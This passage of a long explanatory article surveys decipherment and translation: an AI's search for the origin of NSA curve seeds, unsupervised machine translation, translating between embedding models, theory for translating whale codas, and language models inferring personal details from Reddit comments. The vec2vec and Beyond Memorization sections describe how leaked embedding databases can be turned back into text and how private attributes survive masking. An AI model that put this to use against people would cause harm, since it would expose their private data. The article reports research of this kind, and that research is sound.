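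The finding also limits what the NSA could have done in secret. Valsorda assumes that it could have chosen any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 candidates of prime order, which the standard called for. He calculates that this gives "barely 30 bits of freedom", or a choice of about a billion curves. Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a hypothetical way to plant a weak curve using 70 bits of freedom, and Valsorda concludes that the finding rules it out. The NSA could still have searched for a weakness that affects at least one curve in a billion or so, but everyone else would have had to miss that weakness for 25 years.

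### The guess and the search

Since 2000, the published seeds had contained enough information to identify their origin. The people looking for the phrase needed a different hypothesis, because no phrase would have produced the seeds. Decipherers of Linear A, by contrast, need more data.

Once somebody had the right hypothesis, the search needed little computation. Generating all 2^39 candidates takes about 10^13 steps, which one processor core running a billion steps a second would finish in about three hours. Anyone who had thought of drand48 and the clock could have done this years earlier, without lattice reduction. Cook describes Claude's work as brute force plus some cleverness in deciding what to test, and says even the cleverness resembles brute force at a higher level.

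The employee left out the phrase theory, which may have helped. Anthropic staff had earlier tried phrases and found nothing, and a model told about Solinas's recollection might have done the same. This is a guess, since nobody has reported testing it.

A good prior matters less when ideas can be tested quickly and reliably. A solver who can check a billion ideas can include unlikely ones, since the wrong ones waste only computing time. Mathematical proof is the extreme case. A proof follows from the axioms and a computer can check every step, so finding one needs no new data.

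In the runs that produced the ten published seeds, the NSA's program skipped eleven of the 21 usable candidates, and neither Anthropic nor Valsorda knows why. Valsorda suggests a bug, or a validity check that used up some of the generator's output, but found no explanation that fits well. There may not be enough data to settle the question. The 21 yes-or-no decisions provide at most 21 bits of evidence, so a rule that takes much more than 21 bits to describe could fit all of them by accident.

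## Translation learned without parallel text

Someone who reads neither of two languages can't test a translation between them the way one can test a proposed origin for the elliptic-curve seeds, by checking whether it reproduces them exactly. Even so, in 2017 and 2018 researchers built programs that learned to translate from a large collection of text in each language, without any *parallel text*, which is the same content in both languages matched sentence by sentence. This method, *unsupervised translation*, works well for some pairs of languages and badly for others.

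### Words as points

The method starts from *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers, often a few hundred long, that a model uses to represent words or longer texts. To make word embeddings, a program gives every word random numbers and then adjusts them until they predict well which words appear near each other. "Dog" and "cat" appear in similar sentences, so they end up with similar numbers. If you read the numbers as coordinates, each word is a point, and a language is a cloud of points in which words with similar meanings lie close together.

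The coordinates are arbitrary. Rotating the whole cloud changes them but none of the distances, so two training runs on the same text can produce clouds with much the same shape but different orientations. Spanish speakers write about dogs, cats and cars much as English speakers do, so the Spanish cloud might be roughly a rotated copy of the English one.

If it is, distances alone can reveal which word is which. Suppose the similarity is 0.8 between *dog* and *cat*, 0.3 between *dog* and *car*, and 0.2 between *cat* and *car*. An unknown language has three words, A, B and C, with similarities of 0.8 between A and C, 0.3 between A and B, and 0.2 between B and C. The only matching that fits is A as *dog*, B as *car* and C as *cat*. If all three similarities were equal, every matching would fit, just as every key fits Shannon's artificial language of equally common letters. The two clouds therefore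 have to resemble each other and be irregular enough that only one rotation works.

### From two clouds to a translator

Conneau, Lample and colleagues described the word-matching part of the method in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017). Lample's group and another led by Mikel Artetxe published systems for whole sentences at about the same time. For English and Spanish, the combined procedure would be:

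1. Train word embeddings on each language separately.
2. Find a rotation that lays the English cloud on the Spanish one. One network adjusts the rotation while a second learns to distinguish rotated English points from real Spanish ones. Training aims for a rotation that leaves the second network guessing.
3. Pair each English word with the nearest Spanish word. The most reliable pairs form a first dictionary.
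4. Use the dictionary to calculate a better rotation, and repeat the last two steps.
5. Train a translation network by *denoising*. The program drops, blanks out or reorders some of the words in a sentence, and the network learns to restore the original. This teaches it what sentences in each language look like.
6. Improve the network by *back-translation*. The network translates a real Spanish sentence into English, badly at first, and then learns to turn that bad English back into the original Spanish. It does the same in the other direction, and the two directions improve together.

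In back-translation the sentence the network has to produce is always a genuine one, so the errors are all on the input side.

The fourth step has an exact solution. Put the embeddings of the paired English words in the rows of a matrix X, and those of their Spanish partners in the rows of Y. The program needs the matrix W that minimises

‖XW − Y‖², with WWᵀ = I,

where the condition on W keeps all distances unchanged. A standard decomposition of XᵀY into UΣVᵀ gives the answer directly as W = UVᵀ. Finding the first pairs is much harder, because the rotation depends on the pairs and the pairs depend on the rotation. The program that matched Linear B words with Greek ones faced the same circular problem.

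The program by Conneau, Lample and colleagues chose a correct Spanish translation for a single English word about 82% of the time, compared with about 81% for a version that started from a 5,000-word dictionary. From English to Chinese, it was correct about 33% of the time, compared with 43% for the version with the dictionary.

Sentences were harder to translate. Researchers usually score translations with BLEU, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one. On English-to-French news, the 2017 system by Lample and colleagues scored about 15, roughly half the 28 scored by a similar network trained on parallel text. The system by Artetxe and colleagues scored about 16 from French to English. The best supervised systems of the time scored about 41 from English to French after training on 36 million sentence pairs.

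### Distant languages and different subjects

In *Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Part-of-Speech Tagging with Monolingual Corpora Only*, Zheng (2026) trained systems of this type for 28 language pairs, using 10 million sentences of web text per language. The table gives the BLEU scores for the seven pairs that include English.

| Language | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 41.5 | 47.3 |
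| Afrikaans | 41.5 | 44.0 |
| Indonesian | 34.3 | 36.0 |
| Lithuanian | 11.1 | 18.0 |
| Finnish | 10.5 | 17.4 |
| Turkish | 5.8 | 9.0 |
| Basque | 5.6 | 8.2 |

Between Spanish and Portuguese, which are close relatives, the systems scored about 61 in both directions. (These test sentences differ from those of 2017, so the scores are not comparable with the earlier ones.)

The amount of text was the same in every row, so a shortage of data cannot explain the low scores for Turkish and Basque. Indonesian is no more closely related to English than they are, but Zheng points out that it has many English loanwords. The program splits the words of both languages into one shared set of fragments, so a loanword with the same spelling starts with the same embedding in both languages and acts as an anchor. Turkish also uses word endings for much of what English puts in separate words, so fewer words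 match one to one.

Differences in subject matter also make unsupervised translation worse. Kim, Graça and Ney tested the method on ten translation tasks in *When and Why is Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Useless?* (2020) and found that it performed much worse when the languages were dissimilar or the two collections of text came from different fields. In every experiment, systems trained on as few as 50,000 pairs of translated sentences beat the best unsupervised system.

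A word's embedding reflects what people wrote about as well as what the word means. In parliamentary debates "bill" lies near "vote" and "amendment", while in business letters it lies near "payment". If one collection contains debates and the other business letters, their clouds of embeddings have different shapes even where the words have the same meanings. The method therefore depends on *common ground*, the overlap in how the two collections describe the world. Common ground is also central to theoretical work on translating whale calls.

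### Learning from an ensemble

Back-translation trains a system on its own output, so it can reinforce mistakes. *Ensemble Self-Training for Unsupervised Machine Translation* (Aharon, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) describes two ways this training can collapse completely. In the first, the system copies its input. Translating into the other language and back then returns the original sentence perfectly, so training has nothing to correct. In the second, the system produces the same output for every input, which teaches the reverse direction to ignore what it receives.

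A system that merely copies its input can pass the round-trip test, so passing does not identify the right translation. The researchers avoided both collapses by mixing about 2% of randomly paired sentences into an early stage of training. These pairs are wrong as translations, but they teach the system which language to produce.

The researchers' main idea was to train up to ten models on the same two languages, plus a different third language for each, so that the models would make different mistakes. The program translates by averaging the models' predictions for each successive piece of text. All the models then train on the averaged translations, and the researchers keep the best model.

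They compared this model with the best single model after the same amount of extra training on its own output. On chrF, which scores shared strings of characters from 0 to 100, the ensemble method gained an average of 1.7 points when translating from English and 0.67 when translating into it. The averaged translations were slightly worse than the best single model's. Training on them still helped because they were better than the typical model's translations, so most of the models improved, which in turn improved the averaged translations.

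The gains were modest, and translation between English and Polish remained poor. For this pair, Aharon and colleagues used only 100,000 Polish sentences and a small language model with almost no initial ability to translate between the two languages. Using ten models together raised the chrF score into Polish from 18.9 to 22.0, equivalent to a BLEU score of only 4.5. English–French scores were above 50, but those models could already translate a little before unsupervised training.

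The choice of text also made the test easier. All of it came from European Parliament proceedings, which are available in many languages as translations of one another. The researchers ignored which sentences matched, but the two collections still covered the same debates in the same style.

### Stray translations in web text

Large language models such as ChatGPT translate well, although most of their training text is not parallel. They might have learned to do so from ordinary examples of translation, because web pages incidentally contain many of them. Their ability therefore may not be unsupervised translation, though it resembles that on a huge scale.

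Google researchers had found sentences next to their translations in the training text of their model PaLM, but a version trained without those pairs could still translate to some extent. In *The Reasonableness Behind Unreasonable Translation Capability of Large Language Model*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for smaller traces of bilingual text in three large web collections. Fewer than 5% of the documents mixed English and Chinese in ways that might help a model. Some contained whole sentences with their translations. Others translated only a word or phrase, such as the name of a newspaper given in English and then in Chinese. The rest switched between languages without translating anything. In the Chinese part of one collection, 2,462 documents contained translated sentences and nearly two million contained translated words.

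The researchers further trained a small language model on each type of document and, for comparison, on an equal amount of randomly chosen text. The table shows its English-to-Chinese scores on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality.

| Extra training text | Score | Score with random text |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with translations | 70.0 | 63.7 |
| Words with translations | 72.5 | 68.2 |
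| Mixed languages, no translations | 69.4 | 69.3 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that translated words help about as much as translated sentences, and sometimes more. The table supports "about as much" better than "sometimes more", because translated sentences gained 6.3 points over their comparison text, while translated words gained 4.2 over theirs. Either way, the result offers a good explanation for PaLM's performance, because removing the sentence pairs had left a much larger number of word pairs in place.

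They then removed the word pairs too, by deleting all English letters from the Chinese text and all Chinese characters from the English text, and trained a small model from scratch on what remained. Its translations were unreadable, so they used a weaker test, whether an English sentence made the correct Chinese translation easier to predict. They measured this with *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing among at each step.

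After 10,000 training steps, the model's perplexity on the Chinese sentences was 243 when it saw them alone and 180 when it also saw the English sentence and five example translations. This is a gain of about 0.4 bits per token, though some of it may come from the Chinese in the examples rather than the English sentence. There was no gain from Chinese to English.

Even this faint signal depended on the two languages sharing both symbols and network layers. The purified text still contained digits, which look the same in both languages. When Fu and colleagues replaced every digit with a number word, such as "one" in English and its Chinese equivalent, the gain disappeared. It also disappeared when they gave each language its own set of layers.

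The model was small, and the researchers lacked the resources to train it fully. The signal appeared only after step 7,500, so it might have kept growing with more training, and a much larger model might find more in the same text. Even so, given this result, a chatbot's fluent Chinese is poor evidence that a model can match two languages by their shape alone, because ordinary training text contains so many translated words.

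### Learning Kalamang from a grammar book

Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web, so a language model must learn it from what the user supplies. Tanzer and colleagues used it to create a test called Machine Translation from One Book. According to *Cartridges* (2025), the materials include a comprehensive grammar, a word list and 375 pairs of sentences. A model receives far less text than in unsupervised translation, but the text includes translations and a linguist's explanation of the rules.

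The first models did worse than one of the researchers, who had spent over ten hours reading the grammar book. Google then reported close to human-level results for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could process the whole book at once. The model seemed able to read a grammar and apply it.

In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024), Aycock, Stap and colleagues tested this by dividing the book in two. One part had the example sentences and words with their English translations, and the other had the explanations. They gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model, and scored its translations with a variant of chrF that also accounts for word order.

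| Material supplied | Length in words | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,000 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 18,000 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 100,000 | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The examples made up less than a fifth of the book but accounted for nearly all of the improvement in translation. Adding the explanations did not improve translation into English. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher than the examples alone, but this gap shrank to 0.7 when the researchers laid out the examples neatly with word-by-word glosses. Scores also rose with the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in the prompt. The explanations include Kalamang words too, which probably accounts for much of their benefit on their own.

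A small translation model did almost as well without reading the book. After about an hour of training on the example sentences, it scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang.

Gemini could make some use of grammar when the task required it. It was best at telling genuine Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones when given both the examples and a short list of grammatical features, such as the usual word order. The poor result for the book's explanations may therefore partly reflect their form, since they were written to describe the language to linguists, not to teach it.

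These were 2024 models, and later work has found that models have some ability to learn from rules. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which models learned parts of invented languages from grammatical descriptions but struggled with complex constructions. It also cites a study on Manchu in which dictionaries helped but grammar made no noticeable difference. *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026) cites evidence that models have trouble finding the relevant rule.

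Šnajdr and colleagues also tried to teach a small model the general skill of using such materials. They gave it dictionary entries, a few example sentences and grammar passages for a range of rare languages, and rewarded it for translations close to the correct ones. They left Kalamang out of the training, but the model's chrF score from English into Kalamang still rose from 26 to 35, and its average over five unfamiliar languages rose from 18 to 27. Training the same model to imitate correct translations instead lowered that average to 9, although it worked better on the languages in the training set. The rewarded model had apparently learned how to use reference material, a form of prior knowledge that carries over to a language it has never seen.

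### Translating between the embeddings of two models

Models can also produce embeddings for whole sentences and documents, and many search systems store these in a database. Two models generally give the same sentence different numbers, so their embeddings can't be compared directly. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a program called vec2vec to translate between two models' embeddings without any text that both models had embedded.

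The idea rests on a conjecture that different models, trained on different data, arrive at roughly the same arrangement of meanings. In vec2vec, an adapter for each model converts its embeddings into a shared format, a common network processes them, and another adapter converts the result into either model's format. Training adjusts the whole system to meet four conditions:

- A second set of networks should be unable to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones.
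- An embedding converted into the shared format and back should return unchanged.
- An embedding translated into the other model's format and back should also return unchanged, much as in back-translation.
- Two texts that were similar before translation should be equally similar afterwards.

Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on two sets of a million short passages, one for each embedding model. Both sets came from the same Wikipedia-based collection, but no passage appeared in both. For the test, they embedded 8,192 new passages with both models, translated one model's embeddings into the other's space, and checked whether the closest embedding from the other model belonged to the same passage. A random guess would be right about once in 8,192 tries.

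The table gives the share of correct matches for several pairs of models. The *backbone* is the older network from which developers built an embedding model. One baseline leaves the embeddings unchanged, which works only when both models' embeddings have the same length. The other is a standard method for matching two sets of points, which had an easier task because it received both models' embeddings of the same passages.

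| Models and text | vec2vec | Better baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR, different backbones | 99% | 0% |
| E5 to GTR, different backbones | 82% | 0% |
| GTE to Stella, same backbone | 100% | 100% |
| Granite to CLIP, a model of images and captions | 35% | 0% |
| GTE to CLIP | 0% | 0% |
| Granite to GTR, medical records | 60% | 0% |
| GTR to E5, medical records | 1% | 0% |

The perfect scores for models with the same backbone are little evidence of how well vec2vec translates, since those models' embeddings already match without it. The results for models with different backbones are impressive, ranging from 82% to 100% on ordinary text. Scores varied much more on medical records, which differ greatly from the Wikipedia passages used in training.

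Training was also unreliable. With models from different backbones, only three of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy within a fixed amount of training. The main results come from the best of several attempts, and someone without matched pairs would need another way to recognise a successful run.

### A simpler method with the same result

Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, repeated the main experiment with the same five text models and reached 96% to 100% for every pair. The method needs no competing networks and goes back to the simple rotation of 2017:

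1. Sort each model's embeddings into 20 clusters of similar texts.
2. Measure how similar the clusters are to one another within each model, and find the matching that makes the two sets of similarities agree best.
3. Repeat this 30 times to average out bad matchings, and describe every text by its similarity to the matched clusters.
4. Pair each embedding with the average of the 50 most similar ones from the other model, and calculate the best rotation from these rough pairs.
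5. Apply the rotation, find better pairs, and repeat.

The second step is the *dog*, *cat* and *car* example on a larger scale. Twenty clusters can be matched in about 2.4 × 10^18 ways, so picking the right one takes about 61 bits of information. The clusters have 190 pairwise similarities, which would be enough if each supplied a third of a bit.

Dar used 60,000 texts, including those for the test, and each run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec takes one to seven days on a graphics processor. Dar's method was also far more stable, although GTR and GTE needed 30 clusters instead of 20 and still occasionally ended up at around 90%.

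This result strongly supports the central claim that these models' embeddings have nearly the same shape. It does not test how widely the claim holds. The texts came from the same collection as before, so both models embedded passages on the same range of subjects, and unsupervised translation also works best under that condition.

### What a leaked database gives away

Someone who steals a database of embeddings gets only lists of numbers. Existing tools can turn an embedding back into approximate text, but they need access to the model that made the embedding. With vec2vec, a thief could translate the embeddings into the format of a freely available model and then apply those tools.

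Jha and colleagues tried this on 50 emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company. A language model judged whether each reconstruction leaked any information at all about the original email, which is a low bar. For the best pair of models, 80% of the reconstructions did. One email said that an expense report was ready for approval, and its reconstruction mentioned an upcoming expense statement. Other reconstructions revealed names, dates and lunch orders.

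The researchers also used translated embeddings of medical records to guess the patients' conditions from a list of 2,673 descriptions. When the two models had different backbones, at least one of the ten best guesses was right for 9% to 36% of the records, depending on the pair. With the original model's embeddings, the figure would have been 76% to 100%. Translation therefore lost most, but not all, of the medical detail.

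These tests were easier in one respect than a real theft would be, because the researchers trained vec2vec on Wikipedia passages embedded by both models before applying it to the emails and medical records. A thief who cannot use the unknown model has no Wikipedia embeddings from it, and would have to align the stolen medical embeddings with those of whatever similar text was available. The alignment might fail if the subjects differed too much or the stolen database was too small. In one test, vec2vec matched 81% of passages correctly after training on 50,000 embeddings from the unknown model, but only 1% after training on 10,000.

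Even with these limits, keeping the model secret is weak protection. A thief may be able to guess which of the popular models a company used, and would then not need to translate the embeddings. Scrambling them with a secret rotation would probably not help much, since mini-vec2vec works by finding an unknown rotation. A company should protect a database of embeddings as carefully as the documents, and if the database is stolen, should assume that much of the documents' content has been exposed.

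## How much text it would take to translate whales

Sperm whales exchange *codas*, short patterned series of clicks, when they socialise, and nobody knows what any of them mean. Unsupervised translation works badly when two collections of text cover different subjects, and the difference in subjects is much greater between whales and people than between human languages. Human texts cover subjects that whales don't discuss, such as elections, and contain little about finding squid by echolocation.

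Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, asked how much text a translator would need despite this gap. They work with the Cetacean Translation Initiative (Project CETI), a nonprofit that records sperm whales off the Caribbean island of Dominica. They give upper limits on the error for two simplified kinds of language.

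### Choosing the most plausible translator

The learner has source texts without translations and a fixed family of possible translators. Each translator turns different source texts into different English texts. The family might contain every way of matching 1,000 signals to 1,000 English words, or every setting of a neural network. The learner also has a prior, ρ, which gives each English text a probability of being something a whale might say.

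The learner tries every translator f on all the source texts x₁ to xₘ and picks the one whose output is most probable overall. In symbols, it minimises

log 1/ρ(f(x₁)) + … + log 1/ρ(f(xₘ)).

A language model could supply the prior. GPT-3, an early one, rated "I just ate a giant cheeseburger" about 13 times as likely as the same sentence about a giant squid. After the words "A sperm whale said:", it rated the squid sentence over 5,000 times as likely as the cheeseburger one.

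Plausibility can expose mistakes because the parts of a text have to make sense together. If a translator renders "reef" as "ocean basin", the sentence may still sound fine. But if the whale then mentions sea turtles at the reef, the whole translated passage becomes much less probable.

Goldwasser and colleagues define the correct translation as the one an imaginary mermaid fluent in both languages would give. A translator's error is the share of source texts that it translates differently from the mermaid. Where English has no suitable words, even the mermaid's translation might have to be vague, such as "something about echolocation".

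### The Welsh food chain

In the first kind of language, every sentence states a link between two concepts. The paper's example has four English sentences: sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks, and herring eat mysidacea (small shrimp-like animals). The Welsh text has three: *bwytaodd siarc siarc*, *bwytaodd eog bennog* and *bwytaodd siarc eog*. A reader who knows no Welsh, and ignores the spelling, can reason as follows:

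1. *Bwytaodd* appears in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat".
2. *Siarc* appears twice in one sentence, and only sharks do that in English, so *siarc* is a shark.
3. *Eog* is the only other animal that appears with *siarc*, so it is a salmon.
4. *Bennog* appears with *eog*, so it is a herring.

This is roughly right, and it depends heavily on the sentence about cannibal sharks. Without it, even a reader who knew Welsh word order could take the chain from *siarc* to *eog* to *bennog* as either "shark, salmon, herring" or "salmon, herring, mysidacea". Rereading the other two sentences would not show which was correct.

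The general model is a *knowledge graph*, a network of concepts joined by such links. English has n concepts, and the source language has r of them. For each pair of concepts, the source language copies the English fact with probability α and otherwise has a link or not at random. So α measures the common ground. After m source sentences, with at least 99% probability, the error is at most a constant times

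log n / (α²d) + (1/α) × √(r log n / m),

where d is the average number of links per concept. (The paper's introduction defines d for English, but the full theorem uses the links within the source language.)

The second term shrinks as the learner sees more text, but halving it takes four times as many sentences. The first term doesn't contain m, so more text doesn't reduce it. It covers ambiguities like the one in the shortened Welsh example, where two parts of the network have the same shape. Picking one concept out of n takes log n of information, and each of the concept's d links supplies evidence in proportion to α². If there are too few links, or they match what English speakers believe too weakly, some concepts will always be ambiguous.

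If we ignore the constants and assume 10,000 concepts, getting the first term down to 1% takes about 3,700 links per concept when α = 0.5. When α = 0.1, it takes 92,000, which is impossible because there are only 10,000 concepts to link to. That doesn't prove translation would fail, since the formula gives only an upper limit on the error, but the formula can no longer guarantee a low error.

### Nonsense as evidence

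The second model makes no assumption about the structure of the source language. Some texts, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow", are nonsense in any language because of how the world works. Goldwasser and colleagues suppose that a random fraction α of all texts is nonsense of this kind. Neither whales nor English speakers would produce such texts, so a translator that outputs one must be wrong.

Suppose that a wrong translator mistranslates a fraction ε of the source texts. Each mistranslation is nonsense with probability α, so each text exposes the translator with probability αε. It survives m texts with a probability of about exp(−αεm). If the family contains |Θ| translators, the expected number of bad survivors is at most

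|Θ| × exp(−αεm),

which falls to one when m = ln|Θ| / (αε). This is much like Shannon's calculation for ciphers, with the translator as the key and nonsense doing the work of redundancy.

There is one more limit. If the source language has only |T| distinct texts, repeats expose nothing new once the learner has seen them all. The error is therefore of the order of

ln|Θ| / (α × min(m, |T|)).

A translator that takes a million bits to describe belongs to a family Θ of 2^1,000,000 possible translators, so ln|Θ| is about 693,000. With α = 0.1 and a target error of 1%, the learner needs 693,000 / (0.1 × 0.01), or about 700 million texts. If the language has fewer distinct texts than that, the learner can't reach the target. With 70 million distinct texts, the error would level off at about 10%, however long anyone kept recording.

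The table repeats the calculation for other translators.

| Translator | Size in bits | Texts needed |
|---|---|---|
| A list matching 150 signals to any of 10,000 English phrases | 2,000 | 1.4 million |
| The example above | 1 million | 700 million |
| A neural network with 5 billion parameters of 16 bits each | 80 billion | 55 trillion |

These figures show how the requirement grows, but they aren't forecasts. With the constants from the proof, the guarantee for the million-bit translator requires about 4 billion texts from a language that has at least 67 billion. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that for some families of translators, no method can reduce the number of texts below the formula's figure by more than a constant factor, but that factor is in the tens of millions.

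In theory, matched translations would reduce the amount of text needed only about tenfold. The corresponding formula is ln|Θ| / m, so the million-bit translator would need 70 million pairs instead of 700 million unmatched texts. The gap is far larger in real systems, where 50,000 sentence pairs were enough to beat the best unsupervised ones. This may be partly because the theory ignores the computation needed to search for the right translator, and nobody can try 2^1,000,000 translators one at a time.

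### Why a richer language could be easier

Both formulas imply that a richer language is easier to translate. More links per concept or more distinct texts give more chances to rule out a wrong translator, so translation requires less common ground.

This holds only if the translator grows more slowly than the language. A language with 1,000 words that combine freely into three-word sentences has a billion sentences, but a word list of about 8,500 bits is enough to translate them all. If an animal instead has 1,000 separate calls, each with its own meaning, matching calls to meanings also takes about 8,500 bits, but there are only 1,000 distinct texts. With α = 0.1, the formula then gives an error of 5,900%, which guarantees nothing. The difference depends on whether the parts of a message keep their meanings when they combine, and nobody knows whether that is true of codas.

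The assumption that nonsense is random is more doubtful, because real mistakes can preserve sense. A translator that swaps "left" and "right" throughout would produce almost no nonsense, as Goldwasser and colleagues point out. The second model makes such swaps unlikely because it distributes nonsense at random, but they are common in the real world.

The proof for the second model also requires the prior to give every true translation a nonzero probability. A language model trained on human writing might give a probability close to zero to true translations of the things whales find most worth saying.

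The researchers tested both formulas on artificial languages. For the knowledge graph, they used ten English concepts and up to ten source concepts, few enough to try all 3.6 million ways of matching them. The error fell as the learner saw more sentences and as agreement rose. When they held α at 0.5 and gave the learner every source sentence, larger source languages were translated more accurately.

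For the nonsense model, the researchers gave the learner 100,000 random translators, one of which was correct, and a source language of 100,000 sentences. More nonsense again meant faster learning. Random translators are easy to eliminate because they get nearly everything wrong. At α = 0.1, each sentence eliminates about a tenth of the remaining wrong ones, so about 110 sentences should leave only the correct one. A translator that is 99% correct would be much harder to eliminate. The researchers generated the languages from their own models, so the experiments test the mathematics but not whether whale communication resembles the models.

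### Checking a translation by shuffling it

Even if a program produced fluent English from codas, someone would still have to check whether the translation was right, and fluency is poor evidence of that. Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025), in *On Non-Interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*, give an example from Santali, a language of India. A Santali Wikipedia article was about a disused railway line in Patna, but GPT-4 translated it as an account of the Sarna religion and GPT-3.5 as an essay on wild animals. GPT-5 identified the subject correctly.

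Their proposed test, ShufflEval, works like this:

1. Divide the source into segments, such as the turns of a conversation.
2. Translate each segment separately, without showing the translator the others.
3. Ask a language model which reads more naturally, the translated segments in their original order or in a random order.
4. Repeat with other random orders. The score is the share of comparisons that the original order wins, so guessing gives 0.5.

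A program that invents its translations can't easily continue a story across segments if it sees only one segment at a time. When GPT-3.5 translated the railway article one paragraph at a time, it wrote about forest fires, a revolt against the British, and a thirsty crow. These paragraphs make about as much sense in one order as in any other.

Paradise and colleagues tried the test on languages where they could check its results. They used 15 language models to translate 100 Wikipedia articles from ten languages with little online text, and then texts in ten alien languages that GPT-5 invented. The table gives the correlation between the shuffle score and a score based on comparing the translation with an English version.

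| Source texts | Averages for each model | Averages for each language |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Invented languages | 0.78 | 0.94 |

The correlation was only 0.54 for individual articles, so the test is better for ranking translators over many texts than for judging a single translation. The invented languages are also less alien than they sound, because the translators received long descriptions of each language and its speakers, which nobody can supply for whales. GPT-5 also served as inventor, judge and one of the translators.

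Even a perfect translator would score 0.5 if cows mostly call "I'm here. Where are you?" to one another, because those calls make equally good sense in any order. A bad translator can also score well. If each segment began with a number, a program that translated only the numbers would get a perfect score. So would one that swapped "left" and "right", because the story would still unfold in order. A high score is therefore evidence against pure invention, but it doesn't show that the words are right.

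Researchers could instead play sounds to the animals and watch what they do. This can harm the animals. Paradise and colleagues cite sperm whales that broke off their dives when they heard killer whale calls. They also calculate that playback experiments may not be worth the money at this stage. If each experiment reveals one bit about the best translator and costs as much as 2,400 passive observations, observation alone gets within about five percentage points of the same performance for a quarter of the money. They assume a reliable way to score translations against the observations, and their calculation leaves out questions that only an experiment can answer, such as what a whale would do if it heard a call out of context.

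### What researchers know about codas in 2026

Researchers haven't translated any sperm whale codas. *Dual-Channel Contrastive Encoding of Sperm Whale Coda* (2026) still lists working out what they encode as a central goal of the field. According to Maier's *Listening to the Deep* (2026), biologists recognise about 22 coda types by their rhythm, and the two most common make up about two-thirds of all recordings. Because the types are used so unevenly, a coda's rhythm type can carry at most about three bits of information, though its tempo and the sound of its clicks could add more.

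Most of the recent findings concern structure. In *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas* (2025), a team that included the CETI linguist Gašper Beguš analyzed 1,214 codas and reported two kinds of click sound, which they called *a* and *i* after human vowels. In *The phonology of sperm whale coda vowels* (2026), Beguš, Dąbkowski and colleagues found that these sounds interact with a coda's rhythm and follow several patterns known from human vowels.

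Other researchers doubt that the difference matters to whales. In Science News' *AI eavesdropped on whale chatter. It may have helped find something new*, marine biologist Luke Rendell calls the comparison with vowels "completely nonsense" and says there is no evidence that whales respond to the pattern. A LessWrong post, *how articulate are the whales*, argues that the patterns are physical side effects that the whales don't control. One reader replied that the post had confused changes within a click, which take milliseconds, with changes over a whole coda, which are slow enough for a whale to control. Even if whales do control the patterns, this would show only that codas can carry more information, not what that information is.

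Fishman's *We Are One Step Closer to Understanding Whales. What Now?* describes WhAM, a CETI model that can turn a finger snap into a realistic coda. WhAM has learned what codas sound like, but the clicks it produces carry no meaning. In the theory's terms, it models the source language but supplies neither a translator nor a prior.

The available data are tiny compared with what the formulas require. *Rhythm of the Deep* (Sinha and Chavan, 2026) analysed 1,952 codas from 63 public recordings, and *Music of the Deep* (2026) uses the same data. The 2025 vowel study had even fewer codas. Even if every coda counted as a complete text, collecting 700 million in ten years would mean recording more than two per second, day and night.

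Recordings of what the whales were doing at the time could reduce that number. A translation that is plausible in general could then be implausible given what the whales were doing, which in effect raises α. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.5 would cut the requirement from 700 million texts to 140 million. Context could also provide anchors, as the drawings on the Linear B tablets did.

CETI has begun to collect such records. *Sperm Whales Seem to Change Their Calls When Ships Are Near* (Bassi, 2026) reports that several whales shortened the gaps between their clicks and used one coda type more often when vessels were around. That coda doesn't necessarily mean "ship", because the whales could be adjusting to the noise, as people do when they talk in a noisy room. Harvard SEAS's *Studies Documenting Rare Sperm Whale Birth and Ancient Cooperative Care Released* describes over six hours of underwater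 sound and drone video from a birth in July 2023, during which the whales' calls changed. Researchers will need recordings of more births to tell whether those changes had to do with the calf or with the unusual excitement.

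## Personal facts inferred from ordinary writing

The subject and wording of an anonymous online comment may reveal things about its author that the author never meant to disclose. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) tested how much of this information language models could extract. In one of their examples, a commuter complains about always getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". The comment names no place, but OpenAI's GPT-4 inferred that its author lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn.

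### Guessing attributes from Reddit comments

The researchers collected 5,814 comments by 520 users of the discussion site Reddit. They spent about 112 hours reading the comments and noting what they could tell about each user's age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. GPT-4 then guessed the same details from the same comments. Its first guess matched the human answer 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched it 95.2% of the time. Its first guesses were most accurate for sex (98%) and least accurate for income (63%); for location, the figure was 86%. The researchers estimated that the model cost a hundredth as much as human readers and was 240 times as fast.

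These scores measure agreement with human readers, because nobody asked the users themselves. If GPT-4 and the researchers misread somebody in the same way, the mistake counted as a correct answer. The humans also had more information, since they could see which forum each comment came from and search the web in difficult cases.

Staab and colleagues then used a commercial tool to mask every place, name, organisation, date, age and number it could find. GPT-4 still inferred location correctly 55% of the time, down from 86%. Across the five attributes tested this way, masking reduced accuracy most on the easiest of five difficulty levels, from 85% to 44%, compared with a drop from 78% to 64% on the middle level. The tool could delete "Melbourne", but it was not designed to remove indirect clues such as "hook turn", a driving manoeuvre associated with the city.

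### Thirty-three bits

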